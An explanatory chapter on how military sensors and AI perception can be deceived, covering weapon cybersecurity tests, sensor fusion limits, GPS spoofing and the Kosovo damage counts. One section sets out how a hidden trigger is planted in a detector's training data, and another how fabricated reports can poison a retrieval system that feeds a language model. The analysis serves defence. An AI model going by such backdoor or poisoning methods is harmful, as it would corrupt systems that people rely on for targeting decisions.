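The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed cybersecurity tests from 2012 to 2017 on weapons under development. Its report, *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018), found that nearly all the major programmes tested had weaknesses that could have stopped the weapon from doing its job. One two-person test team got into a system within an hour and had full control within a day. Another made a message appear telling users to insert two quarters to continue. A third took over the operators' terminals, where it could watch their screens in real time and manipulate the system.

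The testers could do all three kinds of harm. Several teams copied, changed or deleted data, and one of them downloaded 100 gigabytes. Another team rebooted a system, so that it briefly could not carry out its mission. The teams often needed only simple methods. One guessed an administrator's password in nine seconds, and others looked up default passwords on the internet. An earlier test of one system had found 20 weaknesses, and the programme had fixed only one of them.

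The detection results are more worrying for anyone who relies on the screen. One team worked inside a system for several weeks without anyone noticing. Another deliberately made its activity easy to detect and still went unnoticed. In one test, the warning software detected the intruders, but it showed red so often that operators had learned to ignore it. The operators of the rebooted system did not suspect an attack because unexplained crashes were normal.

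Some programme officials said the tests were unrealistic because the testers had more information and access than an enemy would. Test organisations and the National Security Agency replied that a real enemy has more time and money. One team had 41 hours with the system it tested, whereas an enemy could spend months or years. Some systems did better, including one that kept out remote attackers but not insiders or people with physical access. The military may have fixed weaknesses before putting the weapons into service, so the findings don't show how many weapons in use today an enemy could hack.

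Progress since then has been uneven. GAO's *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2021) found more testing during development, but three of the five programmes it examined had awarded contracts without any cybersecurity requirements. The Army issued guidance on the problem in 2022. In May 2026, Navy officials said they expected to finalise guidance for the Navy and Marine Corps by the end of fiscal year 2028.

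GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (July 2026) found that fewer major programmes had completed key cybersecurity assessments on time than a year earlier. Only 4 of 19 programmes meant to produce weapons quickly had completed or planned these assessments before their next stage. The Air Force plans two key tests of the B-52 bomber's new radar only after production begins, when any weaknesses will be harder to fix. The timing of tests is only indirect evidence of how easily an enemy could break into these systems.

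### Poisoned training data and hidden triggers

An enemy who cannot break into a drone may still influence what its perception model learns. Crude data poisoning, such as giving thousands of training images the wrong labels, makes the model worse overall, so ordinary tests will probably reveal it. A hidden trigger, also called a backdoor, is harder to find because the model makes the attacker's chosen mistake only when a particular pattern is present.

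Suppose an army trains a detector on 10,000 correctly labelled pictures. An enemy adds 100 pictures of military trucks with an orange square on the roof, labelled "bus". Training then reduces the average loss over all 10,100 pictures:

Average loss = (10,000 × *L*_clean + 100 × *L*_poisoned) / 10,100

Here *L*_clean is the average loss on the original pictures and *L*_poisoned is the average loss on the added ones. The model can reduce both by learning to recognise ordinary trucks but label any truck with an orange square as a bus. If the army then tests the model on 5,000 new pictures without orange squares, it may be as accurate as an unpoisoned one. The enemy can paint the squares on its trucks shortly before an attack.

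An ordinary adversarial pattern exploits weaknesses that a finished model already has. With a hidden trigger, the enemy chooses the pattern first, and the model learns to respond to it during training. The pattern can therefore be a large, plain shape, which should remain visible from farther away than the finely detailed patches that failed when tested from drones.

In the 2017 *BadNets* experiment at New York University, researchers trained a traffic-sign detector to mistake a stop sign for a speed-limit sign when the stop sign had a small sticker on it. The detector still recognised ordinary signs well. *The emerging AI battlespace* (He, 2026) cites several later studies of hidden triggers in models that interpret satellite images. Such experiments show that hidden triggers can work when researchers control the training data. An enemy would first have to get its pictures into a military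 dataset, and later training on clean pictures might weaken the trigger.

Attackers' ways in include public datasets, contractors who label pictures, and pre-trained models from outside suppliers. Models at the front need constant updates, which create more opportunities because staff have less time to inspect new pictures. Testing for triggers is difficult when nobody knows what to look for. A tester who tries 20 shapes in 10 colours at 10 positions has to check 2,000 combinations for each type of vehicle, and the real trigger may not be among them.

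There is no confirmed public case of a hidden trigger affecting a military perception model in war. The Lieber Institute's *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (2025) argued that the United States should covertly poison its adversaries' AI systems. This proposal and the Chinese plans for attacks on data are evidence of interest on both sides, but not of a successful operation.

### False reports and fake satellite images

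False information can also affect a decision-support system after training. Some systems search a store of documents for passages relevant to a question, then pass those passages to a language model that writes the answer. OODA Loop's *Information integrity is a national security must* warns that a state could fill such stores with thousands of fabricated articles and reports. If the system automatically collects material from public websites, the enemy can do this without altering the model or breaking into a computer.

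INSS, an Israeli research institute, points out that this differs from propaganda because the person it affects may never see the original falsehood. An officer may read only a summary saying that a rocket battery is probably in a school, with no sign that the claim began with an anonymous post.

Copied reports make the problem worse. Suppose there is initially a 10 percent chance that the battery is there, or odds of 1 to 9. A report that is three times as likely to appear if the battery is there as if it isn't raises the odds to 3 to 9, or 25 percent. Five such independent reports would raise them to 243 to 9, or about 96 percent. If all five repeat the same post, the chance should still be 25 percent, but software that treats them as independent will calculate 96 percent.

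Military systems are more exposed to planted data as they add commercial and open-source information to their own intelligence. Homeland Security News Wire's *The Data Is the Target* notes that the extra data makes these systems more useful but also more vulnerable. Mixed sources can mislead even when no enemy has planted anything, as suggested by a case in which the US military nearly boarded a Chinese ship.

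Many fake satellite images appeared during the Iran war. In one case, the Tehran Times, a newspaper linked to the Iranian state, published "before" and "after" pictures of what it called an American radar in Qatar. DW's *Fact check* (2026) traced the "before" picture to a genuine Google Earth image of a US naval base in Bahrain, dated February 2025. The "after" picture was an AI-generated version of that image with damage added. *Fake AI satellite imagery spurs US-Iran war disinformation* (Chopra, 2026) reports that vehicles are in identical positions in both images.

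Iran did attack the Bahrain base shown in the fake picture. AAP's *Fake footage of US-Iran war floods social media* reports that genuine satellite images showed damage there, including to the white dome visible in the fake. An analyst who confirmed that the base was damaged might have accepted the fake too, and with it the wrong details of what Iran had destroyed. Those details matter more for battle damage assessment than whether the base was hit.

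Another fake came from an account that impersonated MizarVision, a Chinese company that analyses satellite images. The fake showed the Ras Laffan refinery in Qatar with smoke plumes at nearly identical stages, which suggests someone had copied one plume several times. The oil tanks beneath the smoke matched the real site, so a map-matching program could have confirmed the location without detecting the false smoke.

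A third image supposedly showed that the United States had been fooled into bombing aircraft painted on the ground at an Iranian base. Islam, in *Image claiming U.S. struck painted fighter jets at an Iranian base*, found that Google's AI tools had generated it. Chopra reports that the coordinates printed on it were gibberish. The image is not evidence that American forces attacked any painted aircraft.

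No public report shows that any of these images misled a military. The documented audience was the public, and Brady Africk, an analyst quoted by Chopra, mentions effects on public opinion and financial markets. The United States and Israel can also check such claims with their own satellites. Smaller forces, which depend more on commercial and public images, are probably more vulnerable.

They also had fewer genuine pictures for comparison. During the war, the satellite company Planet Labs increased its delay in releasing detailed images of the region from four days to two weeks, according to The Decoder's *AI-generated war footage is going viral while real satellite imagery disappears*. The Decoder also reports that established photo agencies supplied Der Spiegel and other German media with photographs that were very likely AI-generated. A military database that automatically accepts pictures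 from such agencies could receive false ones the same way.

Asking another AI system may not help. The CyberWire describes a BBC investigation in which chatbots identified fake videos and images as real. A watermark is better evidence, and Google's invisible watermark helped expose the Bahrain and painted-aircraft fakes. But a missing watermark proves little, since other tools may not add one.

### How secrecy distorts the evidence

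Video interception and link jamming are well documented in war, partly because victims notice jamming and captured equipment can reveal interception. There is no confirmed public case of an enemy breaking into a battlefield video feed and replacing its content without the operator noticing. Reports that Israel used a computer attack to blind or deceive Syrian air defences during its 2007 strike on a suspected reactor remain unconfirmed. Stuxnet showed that replayed readings can deceive trained operators, but it attacked a fixed industrial plant and must have taken long preparation.

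The lack of confirmed cases is weak evidence that such attacks are rare. An attacker with access to an enemy's feed has reason to stay quiet to keep it, and a victim who discovers the intrusion has good reason not to reveal which system failed. If nobody discovers it, the resulting strike may be recorded as an ordinary intelligence error.

Secrecy also limits what outsiders can learn from tests. GAO did not name the weapons it examined or describe their weaknesses in detail, and gave Congress a classified briefing instead. So outsiders cannot tell whether the system that testers took control of in a day was a radar, a drone or a supply computer.

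### What signatures, start-up checks and fresh requests prove

Encryption prevents an enemy without the key from watching the video, and would have protected the Predator feeds. Detecting changes requires a digital signature. The drone's computer first runs each frame, with its time and a running number, through a formula called a hash, *H*. The result is a short fingerprint that changes if even one pixel changes. The computer then signs the fingerprint with a secret key:

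Signature = Sign(secret key, *H*(frame, time, number))

The ground station checks the signature with the matching public key. An intruder on the relay server who erases the truck from the frame can compute a new fingerprint but cannot sign it without the drone's secret key. The running number also shows whether frames are missing or out of order.

A valid signature proves that the data came from the device holding the signing key and that nobody altered them afterwards, but not that the scene was real. If a drone films a wooden decoy truck with a heater under its bonnet, it will still sign the footage, and the signature will be valid. If someone has spoofed the drone's satellite receiver, it will sign the wrong coordinates. Authenticated satellite navigation has the same limit.

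The proof also depends on keeping the key secret. Stuxnet's makers signed some of its components with keys apparently stolen from two Taiwanese companies, so the signatures were valid. An enemy who captures a drone may try to extract its key, so each drone needs its own key, and the station must stop accepting that key once the drone is lost.

Start-up checks can detect altered software. A small program built into the hardware, which an intruder cannot easily change, checks the signature on the next program before running it. That program checks the one after it, and so on up to the perception model. These checks can detect that someone replaced the model while the drone was in storage. They won't detect an intruder who enters through a flaw in approved software after start-up, or a hidden trigger already in the model when the manufacturer signed it.

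To guard against replayed footage, the station sends the drone an unpredictable number, which the drone must sign together with its next frame. An old recording fails the check because it was signed with a different number. If the number is 64 bits long, an attacker has about a one in 18 billion billion chance of guessing it. But an intruder who controls the drone's own computer can attach the new number to an old picture and sign both.

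A request for a physical action is harder to answer falsely. The station could tell the drone's camera to turn to one of ten directions chosen at random, then check whether the new view matches the terrain map. An intruder with a recording from only one direction would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of passing three such checks. An intruder with recordings from every direction, or with software that can generate a convincing view quickly enough, could pass more often. The method does not work when the radio link is jammed, because the drone cannot receive the request.

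The check has to reach a part of the system that the intruder doesn't control. At Natanz, a fresh request to the controllers would have failed because Stuxnet controlled them. A request that the speed sensors answered directly, with their own keys, might have exposed the false readings.

Training data and models need a record of provenance, which shows where each picture came from, who labelled it and which models learned from it. If an army later finds that a contractor supplied poisoned pictures, it can remove them and retrain the affected models. Provenance also helps a decision-support system recognise that five reports share one source and count them once. A report can be false even if its origin is recorded accurately, so someone still has to judge the source.

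Separating networks limits how far an intruder can move after breaking into one part. For example, a drone's control system can be kept on a different network from the office computers that receive email. But malware can still reach a system that is not connected to the internet, as Stuxnet did at Natanz, probably on a removable drive. Many American programmes have been slow to adopt "zero trust", under which a system verifies every connection, including those from inside its own network. GAO found in 2026 that most of the programmes it reviewed had no strategy for adopting it, although some said they had no network connection to protect.

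## Does combining several sensors expose a deception?

Signatures and start-up checks protect one device at a time. Armies also compare data from different devices, because they expect that an enemy would have to fool every sensor at once to plant a false truck on the map. This works well against crude deceptions, such as a false satellite position that does not match the camera's picture of the ground. But when sensors disagree, software has to choose which readings to use, and an enemy can influence that choice without controlling every sensor.

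*Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2021) explains the reasoning behind this belief. If at least one source is unaffected, a fusion program could rely on it and reach the right answer. That is true, but the program would have to know which source was unaffected.

### Marzullo's interval method

Marzullo (1990), in *Tolerating Failures of Continuous-Valued Sensors*, developed a way to combine sensor readings when some may be wrong and nobody knows which. He had industrial control programs in mind, but his method assumes a faulty sensor can report any value, so it also covers a sensor under enemy control.

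Each sensor reports an interval instead of a single number. If at most *f* of *n* sensors are wrong, the true value must lie in at least *n* − *f* of the intervals. The method finds the lowest and highest points that lie in that many intervals and returns the interval between them.

Suppose a drone's camera, a ground radar and a radio receiver each report how far along a road a truck is, and at most one of them is wrong. The truck must then be somewhere that at least two of the intervals cover. Here are three cases, in kilometres:

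| Camera | Radar | Radio receiver | Result | Sensor marked as wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10–12 | 11–13 | 18–20 | 11–12 | Radio receiver |
| 10–12 | 11–13 | 11.9–13.9 | 11–13 | None |
| 10–12 | 18–20 | 18–20 | 18–20 | Camera |

A radio report of 18–20 km overlaps neither of the others, so it has no effect on the result, and the method marks the receiver as wrong. A false report of 11.9–13.9 km overlaps both, so the result widens to 11–13 km and the method marks no sensor as wrong. The truck is still inside the result, but an officer who aims at the midpoint aims at 12 km instead of 11.5 km. A single false report cannot do much more than this, because the result cannot extend beyond the outer ends of the two accurate intervals.

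If the enemy controls both the radar and the radio receiver, the method accepts the false location and marks the camera, the only accurate sensor, as wrong. In *Formal Verification of Marzullo's Sensor Fusion Interval*, Rushby (2002) used proof-checking software to confirm that the result contains the true value as long as no more than *f* sensors are wrong, but an enemy may compromise more than *f*.

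Rushby generally prefers a later variant by Schmid and Schossmaier, in which small changes in the readings cause only small changes in the result. In Marzullo's original, a small change can make the result jump. If the radio interval in the example runs from 12.9 to 14.9 km, the result is 11–13 km, but if it starts at 13.1 km, the result shrinks to 11–12 km.

The method also requires that the sensors fail independently and that their readings refer to the same moment. A reading that is three minutes old is still usable, but only if its interval is widened to cover everywhere the truck could have gone since. At up to 40 kilometres an hour, the truck could have moved 2 km in that time, so 10–12 km becomes 8–14 km.

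Very wide intervals are also a problem because they overlap everything. If the software can recognise and discard them, 2*f* + 1 sensors are enough to keep the result reasonably narrow despite *f* faults, so one fault takes three sensors. If it can't, Marzullo requires more than 3*f* sensors, so one fault takes four and two faults take seven. If the camera is wrong only in one second and the radar only in the next, software that combines readings from both seconds still has to allow for two faults.

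A position on a map has two coordinates, which creates another trap. Suppose three sensors report these areas, in kilometres east and north of a crossroads:

- Camera: 10–12 east, 10–12 north
- Radar: 11–13 east, 18–20 north
- Radio receiver: 18–20 east, 11–13 north

Software that treats each coordinate separately finds two sensors agreeing on 11–12 east and two agreeing on 11–12 north, so it reports a truck there. But no two sensors report overlapping areas, so at least two of them are wrong. *Masking Failures of Multidimensional Sensors* (Chew and Marzullo, 1990) addresses sensors that measure more than one quantity.

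The user of an interval must also decide how cautious to be. In Marzullo's example of a chemical plant, a relief valve should open if any pressure in the interval is too high, but a catalyst should be added only if every pressure in the interval is high enough. Similarly, a commander could choose to allow a strike only if every point in the result is far enough from the farmhouse. An enemy who widens the interval would then prevent the strike instead of redirecting it.

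### Why half the sensors is the limit

Marzullo's method combines readings from one moment. Software can also use what it knows about how objects move, which might seem to help it identify the false sensors over time. Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012), in *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, calculated how many attacked sensors such software can tolerate. In their model, a list of numbers *x*, such as a truck's position and speed, changes according to a known rule, and *p* sensors measure it:

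*x*(*t* + 1) = *Ax*(*t*)

*y*(*t*) = *Cx*(*t*) + *e*(*t*)

Here *A* is the rule of motion, *C* describes what each sensor measures, *y* is the list of readings and *e* is what the attacker adds. For an untouched sensor *e* is always zero, and for an attacked one it can be any number. The software can recover the true *x* only if fewer than half of the sensors are under attack. For almost every system of this kind, the limit is ⌈*p*/2 − 1⌉, the largest whole number below half the number of sensors, *p*. The limit is one sensor out of three or four, two out of five or six, and four out of ten.

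Software can't reliably identify the false sensors once the enemy controls half of them, because two different stories can then fit the readings equally well. Suppose two of four sensors show a truck driving north to a bridge and the other two show it driving east to a farm. Either pair could be the attacked one, and no program can tell which from the readings alone, because each story requires exactly two false sensors. With a fifth, accurate sensor, the true story still requires two false sensors but the false story requires three, so software can reject the false one if the enemy is known to control at most two.

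Fawzi and colleagues show that once there are as many rounds of readings as numbers in *x*, further rounds cannot increase the number of attacked sensors the software can tolerate. If *x* consists of position and speed along a road, readings beyond the second round don't raise that limit.

The precise condition is stricter than a count of all sensors. To tolerate *q* attacked sensors, more than 2*q* sensors must respond differently to any two possible states of the world. If an army has ten sensors watching a field but only two respond differently to a real truck and a wooden decoy, an enemy who controls one of those two can create a tie. The other eight can't break it because they respond the same way to both objects.

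The result depends on the simplifying assumptions that the model is linear, the sensors have no ordinary noise, and the same sensors stay under attack throughout. The last assumption is reasonable when an attacker needs much longer to take over a sensor than the software needs to make its estimate. The model also treats every state as possible. In practice an analyst may know that the road to the farm is flooded, which could break a tie. Fawzi and colleagues mention using such prior knowledge but don't pursue it.

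Finding the false sensors is also computationally difficult. The ideal program looks for the smallest set of attacked sensors that would explain all the readings, but no known method does this quickly in every case. A faster method minimises the total size of the disagreements instead. It needs stricter conditions to give the right answer, so it may tolerate fewer attacked sensors.

### How slow drift misleads a navigation filter

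Drones and cars often combine their navigation sensors with a Kalman filter, which repeatedly predicts the vehicle's position and then corrects the prediction with a new measurement. For a single coordinate, the correction is:

New estimate = prediction + *K* × (measurement − prediction), where *K* = *P* / (*P* + *R*)

*P* and *R* are the variances that express the uncertainty of the prediction and the measurement, respectively. A common safety check discards a measurement if its squared difference from the prediction, divided by *P* + *R*, exceeds about 3.84.

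Suppose the prediction is typically off by 3 metres and the satellite receiver by 4. Then *P* is 9, *R* is 16 and the check discards any measurement more than 9.8 metres from the prediction, so a sudden false jump of 400 metres has no effect. But a false measurement 9 metres to the east passes, and because *K* is 0.36, it moves the estimate by about 3.2 metres. If the spoofer stays 9 metres ahead of the estimate at every update and no other sensor pulls it back, the error reaches 400 metres after about 124 updates, or about two minutes at one update a second.

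A filter is easier to mislead when its prediction is uncertain. If the prediction is typically off by 9 metres instead of 3, the check accepts differences of up to 19 metres, and the filter shifts its estimate by about 84 percent of each difference. Bad weather, an outdated map or earlier jamming can therefore help the spoofer even after the original problem has passed.

In *Drift with Devil*, Shen, Won and colleagues (2020) tested how well additional sensors protect against GPS spoofing. They studied the positioning software of Baidu's Apollo self-driving cars, which combines GPS, inertial sensors and lidar scans matched to a detailed map. They replayed recorded sensor data and replaced the GPS positions with false ones.

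At first the result favoured fusion. In 76 percent of the ten-second periods in one recorded drive, even the most effective false positions found didn't shift the computed position by the roughly 90 centimetres needed to take the car off a local road. The lidar made five corrections between consecutive GPS positions, which quickly removed the small errors that passed the check.

In 14 percent of the periods, however, the error exceeded two metres and grew exponentially. The false GPS positions had moved the filter's estimate so far that the accurate lidar positions looked like outliers, and the filter's safety check discarded them. Shen and colleagues call this a take-over and attribute it mainly to periods when the lidar's positions and the filter's own estimate were unusually uncertain.

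An attacker cannot see those periods directly, so the researchers designed an attack that finds them. The attacker starts with a small constant error and increases it rapidly if the car begins to wander. On six recorded drives, when the attacker had two minutes, the attack sent the car off the road in at least 97 percent of attempts and into the wrong lane in at least 91.3 percent. False positions chosen at random sent the car off the road in only 3.7 percent of attempts and into the wrong lane in 0.2 percent, on the one drive where the team tried them.

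The high figures use the settings that worked best on each drive, which the researchers identified afterwards. With settings chosen in advance, the average success rates were 84.2 and 80.7 percent. The attacker also has to follow the car and measure how far it strays from the middle of its lane. A drone has no lane, so an enemy who doesn't know its intended route will find it harder to tell whether it has strayed off course.

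But a cheap drone may have nothing like Apollo's lidar and map to correct its position. Shen and colleagues also tested open-source fusion software that other researchers had developed for drones. Their attack succeeded every time, but random false positions also worked in 95.9 percent of the attempts to take the vehicle off the road. The software was accurate only to about a metre in their tests, compared with five centimetres for Apollo, so these results reflect weak fusion more than a clever attack. Weak fusion may be the more realistic case for a small drone.

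### One object that hides from camera and lidar

A spoofer who gradually shifts a satellite navigation fix attacks one sensor and relies on the fusion software to discard the other sensors' readings. Cao and colleagues instead tried to deceive a camera and a lidar directly with the same object. Paint changes what a camera records but hardly affects a lidar, while a laser aimed at a lidar may leave the camera's model unaffected. The object's shape affects both sensors because it changes the pattern of light and shade in the image and the positions of the lidar's echoes.

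The researchers used software to alter the surfaces of ordinary objects, such as a traffic cone, until the fusion programs of two self-driving systems, Apollo and Autoware, no longer detected them. The altered cone looked slightly worn or broken. In computer tests based on 100 real driving scenes for each of three types of object, the attack succeeded more than 91 percent of the time. In a simulator, an Apollo car hit the altered cone in all 100 runs and never hit a normal one.

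The physical tests were smaller. A lidar on a real vehicle missed a 3D-printed object in 107 of 108 frames. In a miniature set-up, a camera and a lidar both missed the object at 85 to 90 percent of 20 positions. No full-sized car drove towards the object with both sensors running. The attacker also knew the fusion program in detail, although objects designed to fool one program also fooled another about 75 percent of the time.

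These figures shouldn't be applied to military drones. Recognising a truck from a kilometre away is a different problem from recognising a cone on the road ahead, and the printed patterns that fooled models at close range mostly failed from greater heights. But the experiment does show that a single attack can fool two kinds of sensor.

### What researchers have found since 2025

Researchers still know much less about attacks on fusion than about attacks on single sensors. Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026), in *The Next Frontier in AV Security*, reviewed 48 studies of attacks on self-driving cars and found that only a few examined fusion. They also found no defences that take account of whether the sensors agree. Li and colleagues list the fragility of fusion among the field's overlooked problems.

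Khan and colleagues distinguish two ways to combine sensor data. Early fusion merges the raw data before a model detects objects. Late fusion detects objects with a separate model for each sensor and then matches the results, for example by checking whether the lidar and camera bounding boxes overlap enough in the image. Late fusion is easier to inspect, but an enemy can still defeat it by deceiving each model separately, as long as the two false boxes line up.

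One attack exploits a camera's inability to measure distance. False lidar points placed at the wrong distance along the same line of sight still match the camera's picture, so the two sensors appear to confirm each other even though the camera has no information about distance. Khan and colleagues combined an infrared laser with false lidar signals to create phantom objects that sensor fusion registered as real, but only in a digital simulation.

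*How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) reviews 121 papers on cars, ground robots and drones. It points out that a false reading is harmful only if it still has an effect after fusion and every later step, so a successful attack on one component doesn't prove that the vehicle will misbehave. Many published success rates measure only the attack's effect on the component.

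Later processing can also make a false detection more harmful. Tracking software, which links detections from one video frame to the next, can turn an object that appears in only some frames into a continuous track. Prediction software may then use that track to forecast a collision. Zhang and colleagues describe how a false moving vehicle at medium range could make a car brake hard, although placing a false object directly in front of a modern lidar is difficult. Their analysis relies on expert judgement about how errors spread and doesn't estimate how often such an attack would succeed.

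Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied signals that sensors are not meant to measure, such as sound that shakes a gyroscope or radio waves that enter through a cable. In *Understanding the Fundamentals and Implications of Sensor Out-of-band Vulnerabilities*, they conclude that combining sensors cannot completely defend against such signals. If several sensors share cables or a power supply, one strong transmitter might disturb them all at once, although range and shielding would limit this on a battlefield.

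### Checking sensors against each other

Fusion normally combines sensor readings into the best overall estimate, while a consistency check tests whether the readings could all be true of the same object. If video shows a truck moving 100 metres in ten seconds, radar should show a speed of about 36 kilometres an hour, and after an hour's drive the engine should look warm to a thermal imager. The most useful checks involve relationships that are hard to fake, such as heat that rises and falls with use.

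Detecting a deception takes fewer accurate sensors than correcting it. One accurate sensor is enough to contradict a false picture, provided that the real scene would give it a different reading. Working out which side is false takes a majority or some outside knowledge. If a camera and a radar disagree, the conflict shows that something is wrong but not which of them to discard. A system that displays the disagreement, instead of always choosing one answer, at least gives an officer a reason to look again.

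Comparing more sensors produces more false alarms. Ten sensors form 45 pairs. If each comparison has a 1 percent chance of a false alarm, and the alarms are independent, about 36 percent of rounds will produce at least one. Engineers can loosen the thresholds, but then more small deceptions will go undetected. Bulusu notes that attackers have shaped false readings to match the noise an estimator expects, which would keep them below almost any practical threshold.

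A group of drones can also weight each drone's reports by a trust score. A simple version of the score is (*a* + 1) / (*m* + 2), where *m* is the number of the drone's earlier reports that the group could check and *a* is the number that proved correct. A new drone starts at 0.5, and one whose 18 checked reports were all correct scores 0.95.

Suppose two drones with trust scores of 0.95 place a truck at 11.5 km and a new drone places it at 19 km. A plain average gives 14 km, and an average weighted by trust gives about 13.1 km. The weighting reduces the error but doesn't remove it, so the group still needs a rule like Marzullo's to discard the outlier.

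An enemy who has taken over a drone can also let it report accurately until a false report would be useful. In the example, a drone with 18 correct reports has a score of 0.95 when it sends its first false one, and about 0.90 after the group discovers it. Lowering scores faster would help, but it would also penalize drones with ordinary faults. The scores also depend on how the group decides which reports are correct. If it treats the majority view as correct and the enemy controls the majority, the accurate drones gradually lose influence.

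### When several sensors count as one

All these methods count sensors, and the count is misleading if one cause can affect several of them. Engineers can express this with a correlation *r*, which is 0 when errors are unrelated and 1 when they are identical. When software averages *n* equally accurate sensors, the effective number is:

Effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

Ten sensors with a correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to about 1.8 independent ones, and with a correlation of 1 they are equivalent to a single sensor. At a correlation of 0.5, adding more sensors never brings the equivalent number up to 2.

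Satellite navigation is probably the most common shared cause of error. A camera and a radar on the same drone both use its satellite receiver to locate what they detect. If a false signal shifts the drone's position by 400 metres, both will misplace a truck by 400 metres and still agree. A false time has a similar effect. If spoofed signals put several drones' clocks out by five seconds, the drones will all misplace a truck moving at 40 kilometres an hour by about 56 metres relative to sensors with the correct time. Bulusu adds that drifting clocks and calibrations can cause fusion errors without enemy interference, even when each sensor works correctly.

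An error in a shared map can also cause every camera that relies on it to misplace a target. Suppose the ground beneath the truck is 20 metres higher than the map shows. A drone north of the truck, looking down at ten degrees below horizontal, will place it about 113 metres too far south, and so will every other drone beside it. A drone looking from the south at the same angle will place it about 113 metres too far north. The disagreement between the two positions exposes the error, even though both drones use the same faulty map. Ten more drones in the north would not expose it, because they would all place the truck in the same wrong position.

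Sensors that have nothing physical in common can still share errors through the data used to train their models. Suppose one model is trained on daylight images and another on thermal images. If the same people labelled both sets and mistook the same decoys for launchers, both models will learn the mistake, so they are not independent sources.

Finally, the shared cause may be the object itself. A warm metal decoy gives the radar and the thermal imager accurate readings, so the software has no inconsistency to find.

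Whether two sensors are independent therefore depends on the question. The camera and radar on one drone provide separate evidence that the truck is metal, but they count as one source on its location because they share the drone's navigation. A second drone with its own inertial navigation may be an independent source on the location, but if it carries the same camera and AI model, it adds little evidence about whether the truck is real.

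### When fusion makes a false picture more convincing

Combining sensors is most useful against an enemy who can reach only one of them, and against ordinary faults that affect sensors differently. In 1983, for example, Soviet satellites falsely warned of American missiles, and ground radars did not confirm the warning. Radar does not depend on the infrared light the satellites were looking for, so the lack of a radar detection was evidence against the warning. Adding a third drone with the same camera, map and receiver as the other two helps much less than adding a single sensor that works on a different principle or looks from another side.

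The danger is greatest when software treats sensors as independent and the enemy has prepared for all of them. Take the valley with 10 launchers and 90 decoys again, and suppose that three sensors each flag 90 percent of launchers and 30 percent of decoys. If their errors were unrelated, an object that all three flagged would have a 75 percent chance of being a launcher. But if all three flag the same 27 well-made decoys and miss the same launcher, the chance is 25 percent, the same as with one sensor. The software will still display 75 percent, and an officer who would have sent a drone to inspect the object at 25 percent may now decide to fire.

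## Is direct observation more accurate than remote sensing?

An officer who doubts the combined picture from several sensors can send someone to look. People who inspected sites after an attack have repeatedly found errors that aircraft and drones missed. Direct observation during a fight is much less reliable, because soldiers under fire see little and sometimes shoot at their own side.

### Being there, watching a screen and examining the site

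A soldier 300 metres from a truck beside some trees can see it without a satellite receiver or video link, and he may hear the engine or recognise the crew's uniforms. But he sees only one side of the truck and may have only seconds to decide what it is.

An analyst can safely study the truck for hours on the drone's video. This is still remote sensing, although people often describe it as seeing the target with human eyes, and it depends on the same link and coordinates.

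An investigator who reaches the field a week later can touch the wreck, find that it is plywood, and question the farmer. But by then someone may have towed a real truck away, and it is too late to prevent a mistaken attack.

### NATO's tank count in Kosovo

NATO bombed Yugoslavia for 78 days in 1999 to stop its forces from attacking Albanians in Kosovo. *Disjointed War*, a RAND study, describes how hard those forces were to see. Clouds covered at least half the sky 72 percent of the time, pilots generally stayed at medium altitude to avoid air defences, and Yugoslav troops hid under trees and in villages.

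On 10 June, as the bombing ended, US Secretary of Defense William Cohen said NATO had destroyed more than half the artillery and more than a third of the armoured vehicles in Kosovo. Six days later, a Yugoslav general claimed to have lost only 13 tanks. He was an unreliable source, as he had also falsely claimed to have shot down 47 NATO aircraft. But NATO's commander, Wesley Clark, wanted to check, and at the end of June he sent in about 30 specialists, most of them from the US Air Force.

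The team visited 429 locations and found few wrecks. Newsweek's *The Kosovo Cover-Up* (2000), which drew on the team's unpublished report, described a fake bridge and artillery made from logs. A Yugoslav official quoted in The Independent's *How fake guns and painting the roads fooled Nato* said missile crews fired and then left mock-ups in place of their launchers. He said NATO needed at least 12 hours to find the launch site and return to bomb it.

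The published counts differ enormously:

| Source | Tanks | Armoured personnel carriers | Artillery and mortars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon, June 1999 | 120 | 220 | 450 |
| Yugoslav army, June 1999 | 13 | 6 | 27 |
| NATO, September 1999 | 93 | 153 | 389 |
| Newsweek, May 2000 | 14 | 18 | 20 |

The Pentagon and NATO figures for tanks include self-propelled guns, and Newsweek's probably doesn't. The Independent's *Doubts still linger over Nato's war evidence* explains how NATO reached its revised figure of 93. Pilots had reported 181 strikes on tanks and self-propelled guns, which NATO sorted as follows:

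- Wrecks that the team found: 26
- Strikes accepted on other evidence: 67
- Duplicate reports: 19
- Decoys: 9
- Strikes that NATO could not confirm: 60

Known decoys therefore account for only 5 percent of the pilots' claims. Some of the unconfirmed strikes, and some of the 67 that NATO accepted without a wreck as evidence, may also have hit decoys.

The dispute is mainly about those 67 strikes. NATO's analysts accepted a strike if at least one other source, such as cockpit video or a satellite image, supported the pilot's report. John Barry, who co-wrote the Newsweek article, replied in Air Force Magazine's *Letters* (2000) that 55 percent of all the accepted strikes had only one such source. In just over four in ten of those cases, that source was a satellite that had detected the flash of a bomb. By his figures, more than a fifth of the accepted strikes rested only on the pilot's report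 and a satellite's detection of an explosion.

Stephen Aubin, who had defended NATO's count in the same magazine, replied that the second source in these cases was strong enough to remove all doubt. That is hard to accept when the second source was a flash, since a bomb also produces a flash when it hits a log.

NATO said the wrecks were missing because the Yugoslavs had removed them. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *True Blue* (2000), by a consultant to the US Air Force, says that the Yugoslavs used about a hundred heavy transporters and that the survey team arrived too late. Aubin adds that NATO showed video of transporters carrying covered equipment. But the team looked for drag marks and reported none, and Barry says the team found no debris in the craters either. An army may well tow away a damaged tank, but it is unlikely to collect the fragments too.

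The two sides' figures for guided weapons also conflict. Barry counts 40 guided weapons among the 956 that NATO used against tanks. Aubin credits guided weapons with 81.7 percent of the tank kills, or about 76 of the 93. Forty weapons could hardly have destroyed 76 tanks, so at least one of these figures is wrong or counts something different.

Yugoslavia's declarations under an arms-control agreement provide another check, though a weak one. *Disjointed War* reports that Yugoslavia declared 1,025 tanks for the start of 1999 and 1,016 a year later. The drop of nine is smaller than Newsweek's count of 14 wrecked tanks, so either the declarations were inaccurate or Yugoslavia had replaced some of its losses.

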